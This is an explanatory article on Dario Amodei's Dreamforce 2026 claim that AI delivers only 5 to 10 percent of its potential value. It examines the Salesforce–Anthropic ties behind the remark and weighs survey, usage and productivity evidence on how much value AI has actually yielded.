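# Dario Amodei's claim that AI delivers only 5 to 10 percent of its potential value

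## The Dreamforce 2026 conversation and its setting

On 15 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the world was getting perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the value that AI could already provide. He was talking with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, in San Francisco on the opening day of Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. Three days earlier Amodei had published an essay asking the AI industry to slow the improvement of its models. If his percentage is roughly right, most of the benefit of today's AI is still to come even if the models never improve, which affects how much benefit a slowdown would sacrifice. However, Amodei gave the percentage in passing, his company sells AI, and Benioff was using the conference to launch AI products.

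Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which a company uses to record who its customers are, what it has said to them and which deals its salespeople hope to close. The company was founded in 1999, according to the quarterly filing that opencapital.sh reproduces. Benioff is its co-founder, chair and chief executive. Salesforce also owns Slack, a workplace messaging service, and sells Agentforce, a product for building AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a company's software. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the three months to 31 October, up 13 percent on a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026).

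Nearly all of that revenue comes from subscriptions and support, and AI could reduce it. If a chatbot can look up a customer and update the record, employees need Salesforce's own screens less, and their employers may buy fewer licences. Millward (2026), in *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026*, described a company trying to dispel the fear that AI would make its products obsolete. Benioff replies that AI tools are worth little without the data that businesses keep in platforms like his.

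Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, a family of AI models that write, reason, program and operate other software. The company sells the models in several lines, called Mythos, Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and builds products on them, including Claude Code for programmers and Claude Cowork for office work. Its strongest models are frontier models, meaning that they are among the most capable AI models at a given time. A model falls behind the frontier when better ones appear, even though its own abilities haven't changed. Anthropic's best-known rival is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

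### The opening day

Dreamforce ran from Tuesday 15 to Thursday 17 September. It was held at the Moscone Center in San Francisco, according to Kelly's *Dreamforce 2026 live* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026) reports that more than 43,000 people came to the city for the conference and about 12,000 attended the keynote. Benioff spent much of the day talking with the heads of three AI companies, one at a time. Amodei and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined him during the keynote, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, joined him onstage later.

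Amodei's and Huang's appearances were partly product launches. Albertson (2026) wrote in *AI progress and responsibility* that they were meant to promote what Salesforce was releasing that day. Huang's accompanied the release of Koa, a model for multistep work on customer data. Salesforce built Koa on Nemotron, a family of Nvidia models that other companies can download and adapt, and trained it on synthetic data that drew on almost 30 years of CRM work. Only selected pilot customers could use it at first. Amodei's accompanied the release of a plugin that brings Salesforce's data into Claude.

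The plugin relied on AIforce, the keynote's main announcement. AIforce is a software layer that lets outside AI tools read a company's Salesforce records, apply its business rules and take actions without the employee having to open Salesforce. Benioff called it "an interface revolution" and described it as the next step after the moves from typed commands to windows, then to the web, then to the phone. Salesforce also announced wider partnerships with Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, which rent out computing power.

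Kelly (2026) reported in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* that Amodei came on to discuss the partnership with Salesforce, but his recent comments on the speed of AI development took over the conversation. He asked AI companies to improve their own safety practices, recommit to transparency and then agree on standards for everyone. When Benioff asked what had shocked him most, Amodei said it was "the pace of the progress", in the economy as well as in the technology.

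That answer is compatible with the claim that the world is getting only 5 to 10 percent of AI's potential value, though the two may seem to conflict. A small share can grow very fast and still be small, and someone who watches his own company's sales multiply may well be struck by both the growth and how much potential remains.

### The business ties between the two companies

Salesforce and Anthropic had announced the partnership, Claudeforce, on 26 August. Its first product is the plugin, Salesforce in Claude. In the announcement, Salesforce (2026) listed 37 ready-made "skills" for salespeople, including preparing for meetings, checking the health of a deal and reviewing the pipeline (a seller's list of deals in progress). Selected customers could try the plugin at once. Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude* announced the beta release on 15 September, the day of the keynote.

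In *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude*, Nuñez (2026) explained how the plugin works. When a seller asks Claude to update a deal, Claude first checks whether any of its skills, which are written instructions, covers the task. If one does, Claude follows it and sends the request to Salesforce through a connector. The connector gives Claude the same permissions as the seller, and Claude updates Salesforce only after the seller approves. An administrator sets all this up once for the whole team.

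Salesforce charges customers for access to its data and systems, with an allowance that depends on their licence, and Anthropic charges them separately for using Claude. Both companies therefore stand to earn more when customers use AI more. The investment firm KeyBanc questioned which of the two would make more money from the arrangement, according to Millward's *5 Biggest Channel Takeaways From Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (2026).

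Each company also uses the other's products. Claude is the default model in Slack, where it powers the assistant Slackbot, and it is one of the models behind Agentforce. Anthropic keeps its customer records in Salesforce and uses Slack for internal work. The plugin grew out of Anthropic's own use of Salesforce. Patrick Stokes, Salesforce's president of applications and marketing, told Nuñez that customers had been struggling to connect Claude to Salesforce themselves, and that Anthropic's staff had already solved the problem. They were using Salesforce "pretty much exclusively through Claude", and the two companies turned that internal setup into a product they could sell.

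The relationship is not exclusive. Altman told Benioff at Dreamforce that it "would be great" to connect Salesforce with ChatGPT as well, and Salesforce presents itself as neutral among model makers. But it also owns part of Anthropic, so its financial interest goes well beyond the partnership. In a filing reproduced by opencapital.sh, Salesforce put the stake at about 45 percent of the value of its strategic investments on 31 July 2026, up from 22 percent six months earlier. No other private holding made up more than 10 percent.

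In results published on the same day as the Claudeforce announcement, Salesforce (2026) reported $2.61 billion in gains on strategic investments for the quarter, up from $6 million a year earlier. Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 shines amid AI demand* (2026) attributed the gain largely to Anthropic. Salesforce earned $2.33 billion from its operations in the same quarter, so the rising value of its investments added more to its pre-tax profit than selling software did.

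Anthropic was still private when Amodei spoke, but ABC7 San Francisco was reporting that it and OpenAI would probably go public "in the coming months". Benioff called the prospect another gold rush for San Francisco. Anthropic went public on 19 November.

The order of events in 2026 was as follows:

- **26 August:** Salesforce and Anthropic announce Claudeforce, and Salesforce reports the investment gain.
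- **12 September:** Amodei publishes his essay asking the industry to slow down.
- **15 September:** Amodei speaks with Benioff at Dreamforce, and Anthropic releases the plugin in beta.
- **19 November:** Anthropic's shares begin trading.

Salesforce was Anthropic's customer, its supplier and one of its shareholders, and Anthropic was about two months away from selling stock to the public. Neither man on the stage therefore had much commercial reason to challenge the 5 to 10 percent figure. Telling businesses that they have had only a small part of what AI offers encourages them to buy more, and a prospective shareholder could take the same claim as a forecast of growth. These interests do not make the figure wrong, but it needs support from people with less to gain from it.

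### What a model can do and what people do with it

Amodei's remark depends on the distinction between how widely people use AI and how much of its potential value they get from it. For example, a sales team of ten might have an employer who has paid for Claude and connected it to Salesforce. All ten might use it every day, but only to draft emails.

An AI model's capability is what it can do when used well, even if nobody uses it that way. For this team, that includes much more than drafting emails. Claude could go through every open deal, read the notes of past meetings, work out which customers are losing interest and propose whom to call first. Stokes said that doing this by hand takes a seller "like 10,000 clicks" and that Claude does it in about 30 seconds. He was promoting a product, and the number of clicks is surely an exaggeration. Still, handing over the morning's review of deals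 may change which customers the team calls, whereas handing over email drafts saves some typing.

Drafting an email also takes only one request and one reply, while reviewing the deals requires Claude to work as an agent. It opens records, decides from what it finds where to look next, and perhaps changes an entry at the end. The review is more work for the team too, since someone has to connect the data, decide what Claude may access or change, and check the result.

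Diffusion is the spread of a technology through people, firms and the economy. It includes both how many people use the technology and how deeply they use it. In a survey, all ten sellers would accurately report that they use AI at work, but also that they have changed very little of their work because of it. The percentage of workers who use AI therefore gives little idea of how much they get out of it.

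Suppose Anthropic releases a much better model next month, and the team goes on drafting emails, perhaps slightly better ones. It gets hardly any more benefit from AI, while the gap between what it gets and what it could get widens. Or suppose no new model ever comes, but one of the ten works out how to have Claude review the deals and shows the other nine. The team would then benefit much more from AI. Real firms will usually see some of both, with models improving and people finding better uses for them.

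Among Salesforce's own customers, the deeper kind of use was still at an early stage in September 2026. Millward reported that the investment bank TD Cowen counted 40 customers in the private pilot of Claudeforce and up to 1,000 in the open beta. Morgan Stanley found that more customers of Agentforce, the more established product, were moving past experiments, but only a high single-digit percentage had deployed agents at scale.

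That last number falls inside Amodei's range but does not confirm it, because Morgan Stanley was describing a share of one product's customers and Amodei was talking about a share of the value of AI as a whole. The few firms that had scaled up could account for much of that value if they were also the ones with the most to gain, or for almost none of it if they had only automated answers to some routine customer questions.

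## What Amodei said and what the number refers to

The published versions of Amodei's claim differ in ways that change its meaning. The fullest is a Spanish translation in *El CEO de Anthropic advirtió sobre la velocidad del avance* (2026), from the Argentine news site NoticiasNet. In it, Amodei compares the technology with how far it has spread. He says that even if the technology stopped developing now, we would be using "quizá solo entre el 5% y el 10% de su valor potencial" (perhaps only 5 to 10 percent of its potential value). He adds that the technology will in fact keep improving.

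### The wording and its translations

Amodei's exact English words are uncertain. ABC7 San Francisco quoted other parts of the conversation in English but not this sentence. The English phrase "we only use between 5% and 10%" is so close to NoticiasNet's opening line that it may have been translated back from Spanish, so it is safer not to treat it as a quotation. Salesforce streams a recording of the keynote on its video service, Salesforce+, which could settle the wording.

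Another part of the conversation suggests how freely the Spanish version translates. In ABC7's English, Amodei had been shocked by the pace "not just of the technology but of the economic side of it". The German transcript in Netzwoche's *Salesforce-Benioff interviewt Anthropic-CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) follows this almost word for word. NoticiasNet has a longer, smoother sentence, in which AI's progress and its entry into products and economic activity went beyond what he had expected a decade ago. If that is the same answer, the translator tidied the wording and may have taken the decade from Benioff's question, which in the German version asks about the past ten years. The Spanish is therefore probably a good guide to what Amodei meant, but a less reliable guide to the individual words he chose.

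Shorter versions of the claim dropped its qualifications or changed what the percentage measures. RT en Español's *CEO de Anthropic revela qué porcentaje de las capacidades de la IA* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, uses "capabilities" in its headline where the fuller version uses "value".

| Version | Wording, in English | Difference from the full quotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoticiasNet, quotation | perhaps only 5 to 10 percent of its potential value, even if development froze | none |
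| NoticiasNet, opening line | we currently use only 5 to 10 percent of its potential value | no "perhaps", no freeze |
| NoticiasNet, photo caption | we use less than 10 percent of AI's potential | no lower limit, no "value" |
| RT en Español, headline | the percentage of AI's capabilities in use | capabilities instead of value |
| Netzwoche, summary | companies hardly exploit the potential of today's models | no number, companies only |

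The German summary refers to today's models, which supports the Spanish account of the freeze. The only source for the word "value" is one translated quotation, but the word fits both the conversation, which was about what businesses gain from AI, and Amodei's interest in the "economic side".

### Why he supposed a freeze

A share needs a fixed whole, and the potential value of AI rises whenever a better model appears. By supposing that AI stops improving today, Amodei fixed that whole at what present models could do. The calculation he implied is:

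realised share = realised value ÷ potential value

Realised value is the economic benefit that AI produces as people use it now. Potential value is the benefit the same models would produce if everyone who could gain from them used them well. If the share is 10 percent, full use of today's models would be worth ten times what AI yields now, and if it is 5 percent, twenty times. This twofold difference in potential value, together with the word "perhaps", suggests that the figure is a rough guess.

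The figure therefore excludes any value that future models might add. If Amodei had counted the AI he expects in a few years, the potential value would be much larger and the share much smaller. He supposed a freeze only to make the comparison, and it is separate from the slowdown in model improvement that he had asked for three days earlier.

The freeze also means that the failings of present models limit their potential value. Suppose a company does not let Claude write its contracts because Claude makes too many mistakes in them. If checking the drafts would cost more than they save, the contracts are not part of the potential value of today's models, and the company loses nothing by not using Claude for them. A sceptic who thinks firms make little use of AI because it isn't good enough is therefore claiming that the potential value is smaller than Amodei supposes, and the realised share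 higher.

Even if the models stay the same, potential value depends on how much else we assume can change. Take again the sales team of ten that uses Claude only to draft emails, and suppose this saves 10 hours a week. If Claude also reviewed the deals and prepared the meetings, while the team otherwise worked as before, the total gain might be worth 50 hours a week. The team would then be getting 20 percent of the potential value, which is above Amodei's range. But if its employer could reorganise the whole sales department around agents, and the gain were then worth 150 hours, the share would be about 7 percent, which is within the range. Amodei did not say which assumption he had in mind, though "potential" suggests the one that allows more change.

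### Value, capabilities and users

RT's headline changes the claim, because the share of AI's capabilities in use can be very different from the share of its value. Suppose Claude could do twenty things for the sales team, and the team uses it for only one, or 5 percent of its capabilities. That one use might bring 1 percent of the value if it is drafting emails, or half if it is reviewing deals. The mistake is easy to make because the Spanish sentence is about "using" potential value, and people more naturally talk about using a capability.

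The figure is also distinct from the share of people or firms that use AI. If everyone had the same amount to gain, the realised share of AI's potential value would be the fraction of potential users who use AI, multiplied by the average fraction of the possible benefit that they obtain. For example, it would be 7.5 percent if 60 percent of potential users each obtained an eighth of the benefit available to them, or if only 7.5 percent used AI but obtained all of the benefit. In reality some people have far more to gain than others, so the calculation would have to give them more weight.

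The figure refers to how much benefit AI could provide, not how much AI companies would earn from it, though investors might also take "value" to mean revenue. A customer who pays $100 a month for Claude and saves work worth $1,000 gains far more than Anthropic earns. If people learned to use today's models ten times as well, Anthropic's revenue might rise by much less than ten times, because competition could push prices down and some of the improvement would come from asking for more useful things rather than asking more often.

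### Who "we" are

In the Spanish version, Amodei says that "we" would be using a small part of the potential value, without saying who "we" are. The setting suggests he meant companies. Salesforce had billed the session as Amodei and Benioff sharing their vision for the Claudeforce partnership, and Netzwoche's summary mentions only companies. But Amodei went on to talk about users in general and about tools that could still spread throughout the world. His reasons fit better if "we" means everyone who could benefit from AI, at work or at home.

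The choice of group could affect the number. Fortune (2025) reported that a year earlier, at Dreamforce 2025, Benioff had described a "bifurcation" between consumers, who were adopting chatbots quickly, and businesses, which were slower. If that was still true in 2026, a larger fraction of consumers than of businesses had at least started using AI. Consumers were not necessarily getting more of AI's potential value, though, because a person who asks a chatbot for recipes is using AI but may be missing nearly everything else it could do.

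### The reasons he gave

NoticiasNet reports two reasons for the gap. The first is that, according to Amodei, only a small share of the people who could benefit from AI systems yet know what they can do and understand what they make possible. The second, which NoticiasNet paraphrases rather than quotes, is that the technology has advanced faster than people and organisations can build it into their work. From this he concluded that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) and agents still have a lot of room to spread.

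The two reasons call for different remedies. A seller who has never heard that Claude can review deals needs someone to show her. If she already knows but her employer hasn't connected Claude to the customer records, a demonstration won't help much, because the employer has to set up that connection.

Both are plausible reasons to think the world gets less from AI than it could, but they would fit a share of 2 percent or 30 percent just as well as 5 to 10 percent. NoticiasNet reports no data or method of calculation from Amodei.

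It is hard to see what data he could have used. Anthropic can observe a good deal about how its customers use Claude, but it cannot tell from this what an answer was worth to the person who asked for it. Even a perfect measure of that would give only the realised value. The potential value includes gains to people who have never tried AI and to firms that have not yet reorganised to use it, so any figure for it depends on estimating what would happen if they did. Amodei is well placed to make an informed guess, since he knows the models closely and talks to the companies that buy them, but he also has the commercial reasons already described for guessing low.

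### Why fast growth surprised him

Amodei was surprised by the speed of AI's economic spread relative to his own forecast. The 5 to 10 percent figure instead compares actual use with what would be possible.

His background helps explain why the speed surprised him. He helped research scaling laws, which describe how a model's abilities grow as developers train it with more data and computing power. Those laws helped researchers anticipate much of the technical progress, but they don't predict how soon a bank will approve a new tool or how many people will want a chatbot. According to NoticiasNet, Amodei said that he and his colleagues had a prediction of how capable the models would be, but had not grasped how quickly they would become central to everything that happens in the world.

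Both statements can be true. Suppose that AI yields 1 unit of value in one year and 3 units in the next, while better models raise its potential value from 20 units to 40. Realised value has tripled, which would surprise anyone who had expected it to double, but the share has risen only from 5 percent to 7.5 percent. If potential value had instead risen to 80 units, the share would have fallen below 4 percent even though realised value tripled. A low share therefore doesn't show that adoption is slow by historical standards, because it can also result from models improving faster than people learn to use them.

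### Whether the claim was new

Benioff had made a similar point at Dreamforce in 2025, when he told reporters that innovation was "out-stripping customer adoption" and that Salesforce's job was to help customers catch up. Amodei was Benioff's guest when he put a number on this idea a year later.

Amodei had also discussed the subject earlier in 2026, in a long interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, covers how AI will spread through the economy and whether Anthropic is buying too little computing power given how soon it expects very powerful AI. The two topics are closely connected because an AI company has to commit money to computing power well before it knows how much its customers will use. If models become very capable within a few years but firms take longer to adopt them, a company that bought computing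 power based on that capability could go bankrupt before the revenue arrives.

In the interview, Amodei looked further ahead than in his Dreamforce remark. He thought the world was just a few years away from "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI far more powerful than today's. The 5 to 10 percent refers only to models that people could already use in September 2026. The theme was not new, but NoticiasNet does not mention any earlier use of the percentage, so the number may well have been new that day.

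## How much AI is used and what that use has yielded

Amodei gave no data for his 5 to 10 percent figure, but others have measured parts of AI's realised value, the benefit it already produces. Government surveys count the firms and workers who use AI. AI companies' records give some indication of how heavily customers use it, and studies try to measure what users gain in time, output, pay or profit. By the autumn of 2026, these sources mostly showed that use was widespread but shallow. Their findings on what it had yielded varied considerably.

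### How many firms and workers use AI

The largest regular count of AI use by businesses is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000, with each panel reporting every 12 weeks for a year. The bureau asks each business whether it used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions".

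In the two weeks to 20 September 2026, which include the day Amodei spoke, 23.8 percent of firms answered yes, according to a table of the bureau's results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The rate rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 percent by 1 November 2026.

Older figures from the same survey are much lower, partly because the bureau used to ask a narrower question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that had a chatbot write its job adverts could truthfully answer no. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the rate under that wording rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The rate jumped to about 18 percent with the broader wording.

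The Census Bureau changed its wording again in October 2026, after an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this is the new name for AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). Willison wondered whether the new term would affect the answers. The first two results under the new name, 24.2 and 25.0 percent, were close to the last one under the old name, 24.6 percent.

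Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison averaged six successive surveys and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50. Small firms are far more numerous, so they dominate any average that weights all firms equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

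Measures of AI use can differ widely and all be correct, depending on whether they count firms that use AI, workers whose employers use it, or workers who use it themselves. Suppose a town has nine shops with four workers each and one company with 64 workers, and only the company uses AI. Then 10 percent of the town's firms use AI, but 64 percent of its workers have an employer that does. If 24 of the company's workers use AI themselves, then 24 percent of the town's workers use it.

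The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults in the survey had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. This is well above the Census Bureau's rate for firms. Large employers explain some of the difference, and employees may also use chatbots that their employer neither pays for nor knows about.

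The Bank of England runs a comparable survey of British firms, the Decision Maker Panel, which gets about 2,500 responses a month, nearly all from senior managers. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 executives on this panel and similar ones in the United States, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In Britain 71 percent of firms used AI, up from 61 percent in the spring of 2025. The average across the four countries was 69 percent.

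Yotzov and colleagues found that 78 percent of US firms used AI in a November 2025 survey, while the Census Bureau's rate for the same month was about 17 percent. Much of this gap probably comes from how the question was asked. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies that included machine learning for data processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as a user if it ticked any. Only 41 percent of firms across the four countries used AI to generate text. A list may also remind people of software they wouldn't think of when asked simply about "AI", and the question wasn't limited to use in the last two weeks.

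More than half of the businesses tracked by Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards, paid AI companies in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's data miss businesses that use only free tools or AI features inside other software. But Ramp's customers may be keener on new software than the average firm, which would raise the rate.

| Who is counted | What counts as use | Rate | Source |
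|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | any business function, last two weeks | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) | Kent Applied, from Census Bureau data |
| US firms, weighted by workforce | any business function, last two weeks | 32% (winter 2025–26) | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers | generative AI for work, last week | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) | FRED Blog |
| US firms in Ramp's data | paying an AI company | over 50% (September 2026) | FRED Blog |
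| British firms | any technology on a list | 71% (winter 2025–26) | Yotzov and colleagues |

These usage rates run from a quarter to nearly three quarters, well above Amodei's 5 to 10 percent. If he is right, most users in rich countries must be getting only a small part of what AI could give them, because lack of use can't be the main reason for the shortfall there.

### How heavily people use it

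Anthropic and OpenAI have the most detailed records of how people use AI. Both companies sell AI, and outsiders cannot check the underlying data, so it matters whether independent surveys find the same patterns.

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for, based on samples of their conversations. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) separated people's conversations with Claude from its use through the programming interface, which lets businesses build Claude into their own software. It acknowledged that it had "lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions", and in April it had started a survey of users to find out more.

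In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic introduced "observed exposure", a measure that comes closer to Amodei's comparison. It is meant to show which of the tasks that a language model could speed up are "actually seeing automated usage in professional settings". They start from O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. For each task, they take an earlier study's score for whether a language model could in theory speed it up, then look for that task in Claude's usage data. Fully automated use through the programming interface gets more weight than other use, according to The Decoder.

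AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement* reports that theoretical exposure for computer and mathematical jobs was 94 percent and observed exposure was 33 percent. Observed use therefore covered only about a third of what seemed possible, even in the field best known for using AI. These figures measure the share of tasks, not the share of value.

The measure could also understate how deeply people use AI, because it leaves out work they do with ChatGPT, Gemini or other models. It could overstate depth too, since a task can appear in Claude's records even if most people who do that task never use AI for it. The theoretical scores may be out of date, because they come from an earlier study and models have improved quickly.

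OpenAI calls the gap between what models can do and what people do with them the "capability overhang". In January 2026 it reported that the typical "power user" of ChatGPT used seven times as much "thinking power", or computing power for the model's reasoning, as the typical user. The Algorithmic Bridge explained that power users are those above the 95th percentile of usage and that the typical user is the median paying customer. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) used the research to urge governments to spread AI faster. Osborne runs OpenAI for Countries, the part of the company that works with governments.

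OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares typical firms with "frontier firms", the top 10 percent by usage each month. In August, frontier firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces) per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. They also made more use of advanced features. Each week, 21 percent of their active users used plugins, which connect AI to other software, compared with 9 percent at typical firms.

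Agents probably account for much of the rise from 2.6 to 8.3. By June, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, generated 64 percent of the tokens that business customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. An agent that reviews a sales team's deals writes far more text along the way than a chatbot that drafts an email. A few firms that hand long tasks to agents can therefore use far more tokens than other firms, but their benefit may not be greater by the same proportion. OpenAI calls tokens "a proxy for depth of use".

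These ratios are weak evidence for Amodei's estimate, although inverting them gives figures only a little above his range. A typical firm generates about 12 percent as many tokens per user as a frontier firm, and a typical paying customer uses about 14 percent as much thinking power as a power user. But a programmer may have more use for AI than a restaurant owner, who would gain little from using it seven times as much. The heaviest users may also be far from getting everything they could out of it.

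The technology analyst Benedict Evans is sceptical of the idea of a capability gap. In a passage Willison quoted in February 2026, he argued that a chatbot hasn't changed the lives of people who use it only a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day. He suspects that companies talk about a gap to avoid admitting that they lack a product people clearly want. Usage data can't settle this, because they look the same whether a person who rarely uses ChatGPT is missing many good uses for it or has correctly judged that there are only a few.

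Independent surveys support the companies' narrower point that use is light. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Only 7 percent used it for more than five hours, and 28 percent did not use it at all. In a separate survey, American employees averaged about 1.8 hours a week. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was "widespread but shallow at most firms" and mostly consisted of subscriptions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve similarly concluded that most firms were not using AI very intensively, or at all.

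### What workers and executives think they have gained

Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers how much time AI saves them. According to the FRED Blog, workers in the United States used generative AI for 6.3 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, and it saved them 2.2 percent of all work hours. When the series began in 2024, the figures were 4.1 and 1.6 percent.

These averages include people who don't use AI. If the 39.2 percent of workers who had used it in the previous week account for all the savings and work average hours, they saved about 5.6 percent of their working time on average, or a little over two hours in a forty-hour week. That is only slightly more than the 5.4 percent that Bick, Blandin and Deming reported earlier for users in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). Total savings have therefore grown mainly because more people use AI, even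 though the models have become much better. Most people may still be asking for the same kind of help, or they may not be able to judge their savings accurately enough for an improvement to show up.

The economists estimated in 2025 that these savings made the whole workforce 1.1 percent more productive. Workers have since reported larger total savings, so the same reasoning would now give a higher figure. About 2.2 percent is a rough ceiling, because reaching it would require people to fill all the time they save with equally productive work. If a seller finishes her emails early and goes home, she gains free time, but her employer's output per worker stays the same.

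Executives report much smaller gains. In the surveys that Yotzov and colleagues combined, 89 percent of executives said that AI had made no difference to labour productivity at their firm over the past three years. The average reported gain over those three years was 0.29 percent. In Britain, information and communications firms reported the largest gain of any industry, 0.8 percent.

That average is a rough estimate. Executives chose among five answers: no effect, a rise or fall of less than 5 percent, or a rise or fall of more than 5 percent. The researchers counted every smaller change as 2.5 percent and every larger one as 7.5 percent. An executive who suspected a gain of half a percent might reasonably have answered "no effect", and if many did, the true average would be higher. The executives are otherwise reliable sources, since their forecasts of their own sales and employment have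 proved fairly accurate.

The survey's definition of productivity, the volume of sales per employee, may matter more than the rounding. If AI saves a team of ten sellers 10 hours a week, but their employer keeps all ten and sells as much as before, sales per employee don't change. They rise only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people, and over 90 percent of the executives reported no effect on employment. The Census Bureau got a similar result for a shorter period. In its survey for the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, as Tabarrok reported.

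The workers' 2.2 percent is more than seven times the executives' 0.29 percent. The two figures measure different things at different times, so they don't strictly contradict each other, and the true gain at work may lie somewhere between them. Even if everyone agreed on AI's potential value, this uncertainty about its realised value would be larger than the twofold range in Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

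The executives also expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, about five times the gain they reported for the past three. They were presumably allowing for better models, so the forecast doesn't measure what they could get from today's.

### Pay, profits and the national figures

If AI has made workers much more productive, some of the gain might appear in their pay. Denmark's administrative records of earnings and hours allow an unusually careful test of this. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked those records to surveys of workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful. Their first study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, drew on two survey rounds in late 2023 and 2024 with 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They updated it in March 2026.

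Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that chatbot use had no effect on earnings or recorded hours, either for individual workers or for whole workplaces. They compared how earnings and hours changed for workers who took up chatbots and for workers who did not, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as adopters having been better paid from the start. The estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after the launch of ChatGPT. Even the workers who reported large benefits from AI had not gained in pay.

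Still, Humlum and Vestergaard found that work had changed. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and staff had taken on new tasks such as overseeing AI and connecting it to other systems. Some adopters were moving into better-paid occupations, but too few to change average earnings.

The study is strong evidence against a large early effect on pay but weaker evidence about realised value. A 1 percent gain that went entirely to workers would fit within the study's margin of error, and pay is a poor measure of gains that go to employers or customers. The data also end roughly two years after ChatGPT appeared, before agents had become common at work.

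*The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, attracted far more attention with a much bleaker number. It said that businesses had spent $30 billion to $40 billion on generative AI and that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return. Headlines turned this into "95 percent of AI pilots fail". Fortune (2025) reported that stock traders took it as a verdict on AI as a whole and sold, though the report had not quite said that.

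The 95 percent figure rests on a demanding definition of success. According to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), the MIT report put 5 percent of pilots in the successful group because they were "extracting millions in value", and described the vast majority as having no measurable effect on profit and loss. It is unclear whether a pilot that saved $200,000 would count as a success. BigDATAwire objected that the report treated pilots as failures unless they produced sustained profit gains, even if they had brought some benefit. It also pointed out that the report gave little explanation of how the figure was calculated. The MIT report said that about 67 percent of projects with outside partners reached deployment, compared with 33 percent of those that companies built themselves. Many of the "failures" must therefore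 have been tools that people were using.

Critics also questioned the arithmetic. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) raised the possibility that the 5 percent was really 5 out of 20. If 20 percent of organisations ran a pilot and 5 percent succeeded, 75 percent of the pilots failed. Futuriom quoted another critic, Werbach, who called on MIT NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. The 95 percent failure rate is too poorly documented to estimate realised value or to support Amodei's percentage, though the 5 percent success rate it implies is similar to his figure.

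In October 2026, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global made a similar claim, writing that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry. He also saw no sign of AI in productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). But profits are an unreliable measure of AI's value. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs with AI and then compete on price, their customers may get most of the benefit while profits stay the same.

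National statistics should capture at least some of that benefit, but so far they show little. Carollo and colleagues judged that AI has had a small effect on US productivity growth. They attributed the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat more encouraging evidence that industries that adopted more AI had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States. But it did not establish that AI was the cause. Software firms, for instance, might adopt AI early and also grow more productive for other reasons.

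### What the estimates leave out

All these studies are about work, but in the research that Yotzov and colleagues reviewed, roughly half of individuals' AI use was for other purposes. None of that use appears in firms' sales per employee, and national accounts mostly exclude it too, because they record what people pay for. If a tenant asks a free chatbot to explain her lease instead of paying a lawyer, measured output may even fall, although she has the explanation and has kept her money.

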